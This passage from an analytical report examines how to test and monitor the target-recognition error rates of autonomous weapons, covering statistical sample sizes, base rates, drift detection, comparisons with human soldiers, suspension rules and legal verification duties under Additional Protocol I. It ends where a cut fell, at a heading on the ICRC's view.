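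Measuring recall takes fewer objects, but still more than many trials have. If a weapon finds 19 of 20 military trucks, its measured recall is 95 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 75 to almost 100 per cent. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93 to 96 per cent.

### Why video frames are not independent

Errors in frames from the same video tend to cluster, as they do in repeated looks at one truck, so each extra frame adds little new evidence.

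Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. Let m be the number of frames in each video and r the correlation between errors in two frames of the same video, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

Effective sample size = number of frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Liezenga and colleagues' 3,316 frames came from only 80 videos, about 41 frames per video. If a detector made no false alarms in a collection like this, with one chance of a false alarm per frame, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would depend heavily on r.

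| Correlation (r) | Effective sample size | Upper bound on false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,316 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 657 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 156 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 80 | 3.7% |

Different trucks may not be independent either. In the earlier example, the weapon mislabelled either every truck of a given model or none. In that extreme case, 30,000 trucks of 100 models count as only 100 trials, and the upper bound is about 3 per cent. A camera over a busy motorway could record 30,000 different trucks fairly cheaply, but all in one place and from one angle. Testers would learn more from the same number of trucks spread across many models, places and days.

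### Reporting errors by class and condition

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor results for particular types of target. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes networks that learned to recognise ten types of vehicle from simulated radar images. Their accuracy on the test images was 87.9 per cent overall, but 99 per cent for a bulldozer and 76 per cent for the T-72 tank. When the researchers counted the T-72 and the older T-62 as one class, accuracy rose to 92.1 per cent, so in some of the errors the networks had only mistaken one tank for the other.

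The networks also misclassified about 16 per cent of ZIL-131 trucks, and that figure alone does not show whether they labelled them as tanks or armoured personnel carriers. Testers should therefore publish the full confusion matrix, a table of true classes against assigned labels, for every condition.

The rule of three applies to each part of a test as well as to the whole, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. If testers divide 30,000 civilian trucks equally among the 24 combinations of conditions, each combination has 1,250. Even with no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for any one combination is 0.24 per cent, or 24 false alarms among 10,000 trucks. An army that plans to use the weapon mainly in snow would need most of the trials to be in snow.

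### How an easy or balanced test misleads

Many test sets have about as many targets as non-targets, which makes precision look much better than it will be in the field. A weapon with a recall of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, tested on 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian trucks, makes 950 correct detections and 10 false alarms, so its precision is 99 per cent. In the area with 20 military and 10,000 civilian trucks, the same weapon has a precision of 16 per cent, although neither error rate has changed. Testers should report the two rates and calculate precision from the mix of objects expected where the army will use the weapon.

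A test made up mostly of clear examples gives error rates that are too low for harder cases. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 non-targets in a test are cars, which the weapon never mislabels, and 1,000 are trucks, of which it mislabels 10. The reported false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, but the rate for trucks is 1 per cent. An army that relied on the reported rate would expect 10 false alarms among 10,000 civilian trucks, when it should expect 100.

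A test that uses only easy images also overstates recall. If a weapon finds 95 per cent of trucks in plain view and 45 per cent of those behind smoke or branches, a test with only clear views gives a recall of 95 per cent. Where 40 per cent of the enemy's trucks are partly hidden, the true figure is 75 per cent. Public photographs tend to be easy images. Alblas and colleagues describe their public collection of military vehicles as mostly high-resolution images with the vehicle in the centre. Discarding images that labellers disagreed about makes a test easier still, since the classes often overlap in those images.

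### Whether machines will err less than soldiers

Even an accurate test does not determine how low the error rates should be. Some lawyers would compare them with human soldiers' error rates, and expect machines to do better eventually. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, whereas real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to stereotypes.

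Heller cites experiments in which participants saw brief images of men holding guns or ordinary objects such as phones, and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They wrongly shot Black men more often than white men. Participants told guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but they used a lower threshold of certainty for shooting a Black man. American military cadets made a similar error, mistaking tools for guns more often after they saw pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress.

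Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, add a case from Afghanistan. American soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass near the site of earlier attacks, mistook their sickles for guns, and killed one and injured four. A machine would not have been afraid or short of sleep, and it could have waited longer because it had no life to protect. Trabucco and Heller also think that a machine would not mistake a vehicle for an enemy one merely because it expected to find the enemy there. This last point is doubtful, because a threshold chosen for an area full of enemy trucks has that expectation built in.

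Misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghan war, and friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. These figures show that soldiers make serious mistakes, but they are not error rates, because they leave out the people and vehicles that soldiers identified correctly. The Gulf War share is high partly because enemy fire and other causes accounted for only eight losses.

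The evidence about machines is no better. Both articles cite a security product that recognises certain weapons with nearly 95 per cent accuracy as people walk through a doorway, and Heller adds a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods. Neither figure comes from a battlefield test or includes a false alarm rate.

Sceptics doubt that success in such tests carries over to war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a network can fail because of a change that a person would consider irrelevant, and that the failure may be hard to detect. Hughes, a legal scholar, warns that deep-learning software can appear to work as intended when it does not. Hughes thinks its use could be lawful in some very narrow circumstances, but concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use it for target recognition unless it can understand context and people can understand its decisions. Heller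 prefers careful certification before use to human control during combat, and hidden failures are a particular problem for that approach. Certifiers have more time to think than soldiers under fire, but their judgments can be no more reliable than the tests they use.

Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of Maven in which one team member claims that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Maven's record gives that claim mixed support. More than half of its detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia, but during one raid it found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. According to Pentagon figures, human analysts were right 84 per cent of the time and Maven 60 per cent.

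A lower error rate may not reduce the number of wrong attacks. Kraus notes that efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes. If a machine halves the share of attacks that hit the wrong target but an army attacks three times as often, the number of wrong attacks rises by half.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison would give soldiers and machines:

- the same targets and look-alikes, in the same proportions and conditions;
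- the same sensor data and the same time to decide, or else the data and time that each would really have;
- the same option to hold fire;
- the same scoring, with both error rates reported.

Testers also have to compare false alarm rates at the same detection rate. If soldiers find 90 per cent of targets with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and a machine finds 80 per cent with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, either could be better. Testers should adjust the machine's threshold until it also finds 90 per cent of targets, and then compare the false alarm rates.

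Testers also have to decide which people to test. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (2025) reports a contest in which botanists and software identified the same plants from the same observations. The experts were right 61 to 96 per cent of the time and the software 32 to 84 per cent, so the best software was more accurate than the weakest expert but less accurate than the best one. For a weapon, the relevant people are those who would otherwise carry out the attack. Heller points out that if the alternative is artillery, the crew never sees the people it kills.

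*Front-to-Back* (2026) reports a small test in which 25 people each judged 40 pairs of vehicle images, half of them complete and half cropped. They were right 94 per cent of the time on complete images and 92 per cent on cropped ones, and typically took seven or eight seconds. The reported confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they treat all the answers as independent although each person gave 40 of them. The participants were also not under fire, and a soldier may have less time to decide.

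No published test seems to put soldiers and an autonomous weapon through the same combat-like task and report both error rates. Trabucco and Heller, who favour the research, call systematic comparison "completely absent" from the debate. The Maven figures come closest, but they concern analysts and a decision-support system, and a single accuracy figure does not separate false alarms from missed detections. An army could make part of this comparison by showing experienced gunners the recordings from a weapon's trials, with a time limit, noise and too little sleep. It could not reproduce the fear of death, so the gunners would probably make fewer mistakes than in combat.

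## Monitoring accuracy while the weapon is in use

Tests give an army an estimate of a weapon's error rates, but those rates can change once the weapon is in use. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, note that a long conflict changes the surroundings a system was trained on, and that a new uniform or legal definition can also reduce its accuracy. Measuring the current rates requires knowing what each object really was, which engineers call the ground truth. Testers know the ground truth on a test range because they placed the objects there themselves, but in war it is often missing.

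### Which objects get checked

An army mostly inspects what it has attacked. If reviewers establish that 19 of the 119 trucks the weapon attacked were military, they know its precision was 16 per cent. They still don't know its recall or its false alarm rate, because those also depend on how many trucks of each kind it left alone.

| Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
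|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 16% | 95% | 1% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 16% | 9.5% | 10% |

Air defence is a partial exception. A ship's crew learns of a missed missile when it hits, but a missed truck just drives on.

Attacks also destroy evidence. An explosion can burn a truck's markings and cargo, and a single-use munition destroys its own camera and memory, so its images survive only if it transmitted them first. Few people visit the site afterwards to check what was hit. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, examines more than 1,300 American assessments of alleged civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State. Officials visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses in one other. They relied mainly on video that aircraft had recorded to judge damage to the enemy, which often lasted only seconds or minutes. A former senior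 official told Khan that "inside the military, you would almost never know" about a misidentified target. In a different set of American investigations, military personnel spoke to civilian witnesses more often, but still in only 21.5 per cent of cases, according to The Intercept (2020).

Some errors are more likely to be discovered than others. RAND, an American research organisation that assessed the Pentagon's procedures, found that military sources are good at detecting harm to people in the open or in vehicles, but worse at detecting harm inside buildings. A weapon could therefore seem more accurate in a town than in a desert only because more of its errors in the town go undetected.

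The information needed to judge an attack can take years to become public. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American helicopter attack in Syria in 2019 that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven had detected their vehicle after human analysts missed it, and a commander ordered the attack. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is still classified, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate for them.

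### When reviewers confuse the same objects

Reviewers who inspect a strike can be wrong too. Class overlap makes this more likely, because a civilian truck that the weapon classified as military may also look military to a person watching the video.

An evaluator can correct for reviewers' errors if their sensitivity and specificity are known. Sensitivity is the share of correct attacks that reviewers judge correct, and specificity is the share of wrong attacks that they judge wrong.

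True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that reviewers correctly identify 90 per cent of correct attacks and 90 per cent of wrong ones, and that they judge 86 per cent of all attacks correct. The true share of correct attacks is (0.86 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 95 per cent. The observed share is too low because reviewers marked more correct attacks as wrong than wrong attacks as correct.

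The correction also magnifies sampling error because it divides by a number smaller than 1. A sampling error of 2 percentage points in the observed share becomes 2.5 points in the corrected share. If the reviewers are right only 60 per cent of the time, the divisor is 0.2 and the same error becomes 10 points. The observed share will then be between 40 and 60 per cent on average, whatever the weapon's accuracy. A sample that reaches 62 per cent by chance gives an impossible corrected share of 110 per cent.

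Reviewers can do far worse than 90 per cent. RAND cites a study of American operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessments from air video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigations later found them. The study covered whether civilians had been hurt, not whether the target was the right one, and it included only cases investigated on the ground. Still, it is a reason to measure reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it.

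The formula fails when the reviewers and the weapon make the same mistakes. Suppose a weapon attacks 70 military trucks and 30 old army trucks that now belong to farmers. The reviewers scored 90 per cent in an exercise with ordinary traffic, but they recognise only 20 per cent of the farmers' trucks as civilian. They judge 63 of the military trucks and 24 of the farmers' trucks to be correct targets, so the observed share is 87 per cent. With the exercise figures, the formula estimates the true share at 96 per cent, but it is 70 per cent. An evaluator needs the reviewers' error rates on the objects that the weapon labels as targets, which are often the hardest to classify.

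The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991 shows how far reported accuracy can exceed actual accuracy. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. According to an account published by PBS, most if not all of these targets now appear to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects with similar signatures. Infrared and radar could not distinguish some of the trucks from launchers. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* cites the same conclusion from the official Gulf War Air Power Survey. People chose these targets, but an autonomous weapon with the same sensors would have faced the same overlap. If an evaluator had counted the crews' reports as verification, precision would have looked close to 100 per cent when it may have been close to zero.

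### Losing count in a crowded area

Crowded scenes cause a different problem, because the evaluator may not know how many objects the weapon examined and so cannot calculate the false alarm rate. Ten false alarms are a rate of 1 per cent if the weapon examined 1,000 civilian trucks, but 0.01 per cent if it examined 100,000.

A false alarm rate calculated from the weapon's own log may be too low. A tracker that loses a truck behind a building and finds it again may record it as a new object. If this happens twice per truck, 10,000 civilian trucks become 30,000 entries. If 100 of those trucks were mislabelled as targets, an evaluator who divides by the number of entries gets a false alarm rate of 0.33 per cent instead of the true 1 per cent.

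Matching a strike to the detection that led to it can also be hard. If several munitions hit a car park within minutes, reviewers may find six burnt vehicles and not know which munition targeted which vehicle. A burnt bus could be the result of a false alarm, or of a munition that correctly targeted a truck next to the bus and missed.

Such problems were common in records from the war against Islamic State, even though people planned the strikes. The American military rejected one of the war's largest casualty claims, near a hospital in Mosul, because it could not narrow down the possible strikes without the time of day. *“Mistakes” in War* also describes logged coordinates more than 2 kilometres from the place hit in one case and more than 8 in another. One officer wrote that the strike log was "not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes".

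RAND found that staff typed some entries by hand, and that one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of a video database. After one intense series of strikes, ten people worked full time to reconstruct three days of events. An autonomous weapon could record its position, time and images automatically, which would remove the typing errors. But its records may end up in several places, such as the munition, the launcher and a headquarters server. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards institute NIST, lists such fragmented logging among the obstacles that practitioners described.

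### How many strikes it takes to notice a change

Even with perfect reviewers and complete records, an army needs many verified strikes to tell a real change from bad luck. Let p₀ be the old share of attacks that hit the wrong target, and p₁ the new one. Suppose that the army accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false warning when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change when it is real. The number of verified strikes it needs is approximately:

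n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise from 8 to 16 per cent, this gives about 90 strikes. Smaller shares take much longer.

| Old share of wrong attacks | New share | Verified strikes needed | Wrong attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 90 | 14 |
| 4% | 8% | 190 | 15 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 16 |

The last column hardly changes. Whatever the starting share, the army should expect about 15 wrong attacks before it has a good chance of noticing that the share has doubled.

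These figures count only verified strikes. If reviewers can verify one strike in five, it takes about 450 strikes, about 72 of them wrong attacks, to notice a rise in the error rate from 8 to 16 per cent. Reviewer error adds to the delay. The number of verified strikes needed rises from 90 to about 230 if reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time, and to about 5,900 if they are right 60 per cent of the time.

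Checking the total after every strike does not avoid this problem, because each check is another chance of a false warning, and an army that checks often has to set a stricter limit for each check. Frequent checks are still useful for detecting large changes. If the weapon suddenly starts to hit the wrong target half the time, ten or twenty verified strikes are enough to show it.

### Sampling objects the weapon did not attack

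To estimate recall, the army has to inspect some of the objects the weapon did not attack. The weapon could store images of a random sample of them for people to label later.

This works tolerably where targets are common. In the area with 2,000 military and 10,000 civilian trucks, the weapon labels 1,900 military trucks and 100 civilian ones as military. Of the 10,000 trucks it leaves alone, 100 are military. A random sample of 1,000 of these should contain about 10 military trucks, which gives an estimated recall of 95 per cent, with a margin from about 91 to 98. In the area with only 20 military trucks, the weapon misses one, and a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

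The reviewers' errors matter even more here. If they mistake 10 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones, they will report about 108 missed targets in the first area's sample of 1,000, but only 9 of those will be real.

A more efficient sample concentrates on doubtful objects. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests that when labels are scarce, people should label the cases on which a model is most uncertain, because it often performs badly on them. For a weapon, those would be trucks that scored just below the threshold. But this sample would miss high-confidence errors, such as a camouflaged launcher with a very low score. To estimate the error rate for all trucks, an evaluator also has to give more weight to those that were less likely to be sampled. If the weapon stores data on every doubtful truck but only one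 in 100 of the rest, each missed target found among the rest counts as 100.

A sample of stored objects doesn't include vehicles that the detection step missed. The weapon therefore also has to store some whole images, chosen at random, and people have to search them for missed vehicles.

Reporters for The New York Times took a similar approach when they investigated American air strikes. They sampled allegations that the military had dismissed as well as ones it had accepted, and in Afghanistan they added cases missing from the Pentagon documents they had obtained. They found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted.

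### Independent evidence

A second source helps most when it measures something the weapon's sensor does not. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors in Iraq found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles. A person standing beside a wreck can recognize a fuel tank that looked like a missile from the air. The inspectors arrived after the fighting, too late to correct the campaign.

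Another aircraft can watch the strike, but its camera may confuse the same objects if it is similar to the weapon's, and it can't see under a collapsed roof. Surveillance aircraft were also in such demand during the war against Islamic State that, according to RAND, missions competed for them.

Hospitals also struggle to get correct labels quickly, and some use substitutes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a method by Coombs and colleagues for monitoring software that reads medical images. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, a program compares them with the software's predictions, and people examine the cases where the two disagree. An army could similarly compare a weapon's labels with intercepted reports of enemy losses. But the substitute labels also contain errors, so someone has to check them too, and reviewing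 only disagreements misses cases where both sources make the same error.

### Watching for changes in the input data

Engineers can look for signs that accuracy may have fallen, even before anyone has verified the weapon's identifications, by comparing its sensor data with its test data. They might track the brightness of the images, the size of objects, or the distribution of scores. A lasting change is called data drift.

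This can be much faster than counting wrong attacks. In the earlier example, snow raises the average score of civilian trucks from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 100 trucks has a standard error of 0.1, so the shift is unmistakable after 100 trucks, and no one has to inspect destroyed vehicles to detect it.

A change that matters can be too small to detect in the average score. Suppose that farmers in an area with 10,000 civilian trucks buy 20 old army trucks, which score 4 on average. The average score of all the trucks rises by less than 0.01, which is about the size of random variation. At a threshold of 2.33, the weapon will label about 19 of those 20 trucks as targets.

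Some changes do not affect the sensor data. If an enemy unit surrenders and drives its trucks to a collection point, the trucks look the same as they did the day before. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that software advising commanders may drift in ways its operators can't detect.

Many warnings will not indicate a real problem. If engineers check 50 features of the data every day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false warning, there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one warning on a day when nothing has changed. If they require stronger evidence before each warning, they will get fewer false warnings but notice real changes later. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lack agreed baselines and limits for deciding when a deviation requires action.

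### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another approach is to estimate the error rate from the detector's own outputs. The simplest method averages its confidence scores. If the average is 90 per cent, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent.

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used measured radar echoes to test detectors that pick out targets from sea clutter, the unwanted echoes that waves produce. When the clutter differed from the training data, the detectors often stayed confident while they were wrong. Error rates estimated from their average confidence were therefore too low, especially when the true error rate was high and a warning was most needed.

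A second method estimates the error rate by counting low-confidence objects instead. If 5 per cent of labels were wrong in testing, engineers find the confidence level that 5 per cent of the test objects fell below, then count how many field objects fall below it. The method did somewhat better but still understated high error rates.

Zang and colleagues propose a method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), that also uses the class proportions in the training data. It labels every field object so that the labels as a whole match those proportions. Each label has a penalty of 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to that class for that object. If the detector is 90 per cent sure that an echo is clutter, the penalty for labelling it a target is 0.9. The method finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty, and the average penalty per object is the estimated error rate. A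 variant, TPOT, reduces the influence of a few extreme outputs. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and the true error rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Count of low-confidence objects | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The improvement is large, but it depends on the class proportions. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not detect errors that leave these proportions unchanged. If a weapon starts to label ten civilian trucks as military and ten more military trucks as civilian, the total labelled as military stays the same. The method can also report errors that did not happen. If half the training examples were targets but only one in 500 objects in the field is, even a perfect detector would seem to be wrong about half the time. To avoid this,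 an army would have to replace the training proportions with a good estimate of the local base rate, which it may not have.

When the army does have such an estimate, it can subtract it from the number of labels to get the minimum number of false alarms. If intelligence puts the number of military trucks in an area at 20 and the weapon labels 119, at least 99 of those labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the weapon made 101 errors (100 false alarms and one missed detection), so the subtraction accounts for nearly all of them without an inspection.

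Engineers sometimes train a second detector and treat its disagreements with the first as a sign of errors. Zang and colleagues point out that two detectors with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement can make the error rate look lower than it is.

### Rules for suspending use

Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on it, so the army should decide before deployment what will make it stop using the weapon. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied American acquisition rules to a hypothetical system that recommends targets. The rules explicitly supported testing the system, but only partly specified how to detect drift, when to retrain the system and what level of performance to require.

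One possible rule is to suspend the weapon whenever 4 or more of the last 20 verified strikes hit the wrong target. For a single batch of 20 strikes, the chance of suspension would be:

| True share of wrong attacks | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|
| 8% (as expected) | 7% |
| 16% | 40% |
| 32% | 92% |

The rule catches a fourfold rise quickly but misses a doubling more than half the time. A limit of 3 would catch more doublings, but it would also have about a 21 per cent chance of stopping a weapon that is working as expected.

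Because verified strikes accumulate slowly, the army also needs rules that don't depend on them. It could suspend use of the weapon when the first snow falls, refugees enter the area, the enemy starts using a new vehicle, or a software update changes the scores. A single wrong attack can also justify suspension if its cause is likely to recur in other munitions with the same software.

Suspending use of a weapon also carries risks. If a ship's crew turns off its automatic gun, the ship may be unable to stop the next missile, so operators of a missile-defence system might switch to manual control instead. An enemy who learns the rules for suspension could also trigger it on purpose, for example with decoys that change the input data. An order to suspend use may come too late for munitions already in the air if they have no working link to receive it.

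### Supervising many alerts

Many of these remedies require a person to review alerts, and there can be more alerts than that person has time to review. If a weapon labels 119 trucks in an hour and a supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes the whole hour. At three minutes each, it would take almost six hours.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional account of an attack that uses real kinds of technology. The analyst in the story has three minutes to review the evidence, runs out of time, skips the rest and accepts the software's conclusion. The story illustrates automation bias, but because it is fiction, it can't show how often this happens.

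People watching live video missed evidence of a child before the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed civilians, including children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found that evidence in footage from two minutes before the strike. Said had weeks to review the material, while those who carried out the strike had hours to take in the same data, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He also knew what to look for, and remarked that "you have to be looking for it". The analysts were watching one target, and a supervisor of 20 munitions would have less time for each.

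Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring as systems grow faster and more complex. These are expert opinions, not measurements of how many errors supervisors catch.

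An army could measure this itself in exercises by mixing recorded images of known civilian and military trucks into the stream of alerts and counting how many of each the supervisors judge correctly at 10, 50 or 100 alerts an hour. The result would show how many weapons one person can supervise. If the weapon had labelled the recorded images as targets, the exercise would also give the sensitivity and specificity used to correct for reviewer error, at least at those alert rates.

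## Checking legality before and during an attack

A weapon's error rates are not enough to determine whether a particular attack with it is lawful, and each legal check needs a different measurement. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but some of its rules also bind every state as customary law. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) counts the duty to verify targets among these customary rules.

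| Check | What the rule requires | Error measure that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon review | A state determines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances | Recall and false alarm rate in the expected conditions of use |
| Verification | Attackers do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | The probability that this particular object is a lawful target |
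| Doubt | In case of doubt, attackers presume that a person, or an object normally used by civilians, is civilian | The lowest probability at which the weapon will attack |
| Proportionality | Attackers hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Expected harm to people and property near real targets |
| Cancellation or suspension | Attackers do everything feasible to stop if the target turns out not to be a military objective, or the harm would be excessive | The share of wrong attacks that someone or something stops in time |

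### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use. One ground for rejecting it is that it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning users can't direct it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires.

According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon's performance depends on whether its target profile meets the legal definition of a military objective, how accurate its sensor is, how reliable its software is, and how accurately it strikes. A measured false alarm rate covers the sensor and the software. A weapon with no false alarms could still fail the review if its target class includes objects the law protects.

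The protocol sets no maximum error rate, so an approval is useful only if it names the conditions it covers. The reviewer could approve the weapon for a stated threshold, season, viewing angle and maximum number of civilian vehicles, if the test was large enough to support the claimed rates.

The ICRC also considers a weapon unlawful if its users can't understand, predict or explain its output, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". False alarms differ from the random scatter of artillery shells, to which a developer might compare them. Gunners know only how widely shells will scatter, but the shells land around a point that a person chose, whereas a false alarm can happen anywhere in the weapon's area. Measured error rates can help predict how many errors will occur in conditions like those of the test, but not where. The ICRC does not think such probabilities would be enough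 for complex swarms that use machine learning.

A state has to repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. Software updates in the field, such as those Scaleout sends to its drones, could therefore each need a new review. An army that wants frequent updates will need a fast review process.

A weapon can pass the review and still be unlawful to use in a particular place. The ICRC's example is a weapon that attacks troop carriers in an area where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Using it there would be an indiscriminate attack, even if the same weapon were lawful in an area without such vehicles.

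### What makes something a military objective

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a hotel by use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it.

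Class overlap matters in law because a sensor may not record the fact that makes an attack lawful.

| Possible target | What makes it a lawful target | What a sensor can show |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Its nature | Speed, size and flight path |
| Warship | Its nature | Shape, sound and radar signature |
| Truck of a civilian model | Its current use by enemy forces | Model and movement, but seldom the cargo or destination |
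| Hotel | Its current use by troops | The building, and perhaps soldiers outside |
| Person | Combatant status or direct participation in hostilities, unless the person has surrendered or is defenceless | Posture, clothing and sometimes a weapon, but seldom intent |

The ICRC compares two weapons. One recognises a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other attacks utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers, but fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. If an army requisitions a civilian truck to take soldiers to the front, the truck is a military objective only while it is being used that way.

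The legal status of people is even harder to judge. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses protection for that time. The two thefts could look identical on video. Even a clear signal such as a white flag can have a disputed meaning. Canada and the United States are among the states that regard it as a request to negotiate, while Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender. Detecting white flags perfectly would therefore not be enough to establish what the soldier holding one intends.

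Errors can also occur when the target class is military by nature, as missiles and tanks are. The British Tornado jet that a Patriot shot down in 2003 fitted a profile for missiles, and an old tank on a plinth in a town square would fit a profile for tanks.

A legal reviewer can't simply adopt the tester's count of true positives and false alarms. The tester counts an enemy truck as a correct detection even if its crew has surrendered and handed it over, though attacking it may then be unlawful. Conversely, if the weapon mistakes an enemy rocket launcher for a supply truck, the tester records a false alarm, but the launcher is still a military objective.

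### Sari's argument about verification

Article 57 of the protocol makes the people who plan an attack, or decide on it, responsible for checking the target as far as is feasible. Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides this duty into four elements, which apply to the truck example as follows:

- **Gathering information.** The munition's camera records a truck, and intelligence reports may say which roads the enemy uses.
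- **Assessing its reliability.** Someone or something judges how far to trust the image and the reports.
- **Legal characterisation.** Someone determines that the enemy's supply trucks are military objectives.
- **Individuation.** Someone or something confirms that the truck about to be hit is one of those trucks.

Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object selected, because the article refers to "the objectives to be attacked". Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Military manuals and court decisions support this reading. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place and required a case-by-case decision.

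An operator who launches an autonomous weapon against a class of targets, such as trucks, can complete the legal characterisation of the class but can't confirm anything about the individual truck, because nobody yet knows which one the weapon will select. Sari concludes that verification can't be complete when the weapon is activated, and that the weapon itself has to finish it.

The same gap exists when people choose every target. Under NATO doctrine, headquarters staff validate a target from a folder of intelligence, perhaps weeks before the attack. Somebody still has to identify the actual object just before the attack, and an autonomous weapon takes over that step.

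How well it can do so depends on what it senses. Sari compares two arrangements modelled on real Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area, searches for emissions from hostile air-defence radars and dives on a radar whose emissions match its stored library. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera. An operator normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines a version that searches for several types of target by itself.

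| Element | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detects radar emissions in its area | Searches its area with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | Compares the emission with stored signatures | Compares the image with features learned in training |
| Legal characterisation | Operator, before launch | Operator, before launch |
| Individuation | Matches one emitter and attacks at once | Ranks the matching objects, then tracks one until it strikes |

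The Harpy responds to the hostile radar emissions that define its target class. A camera-guided weapon relies on features that suggest military status, such as the outline of a gun barrel, and it has to track the right object from detection to impact. A munition that targets supply trucks has the same difficulties, and its features are less reliable because a civilian truck may share all of them. The Harpy's advantage is also limited, because a radar's signature doesn't show whose it is if both sides have bought the same model.

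Sari reads Article 57 as not reserving these tasks for people. The article binds those who plan or decide on an attack, but it does not specify what instruments they may use. Sari sets two conditions on delegation. If people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, they must take part, other things being equal. An army may leave all four elements to the weapon only if the weapon can meet the legal standard of doubt and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

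### The ICRC's view that users must assess every possible strike

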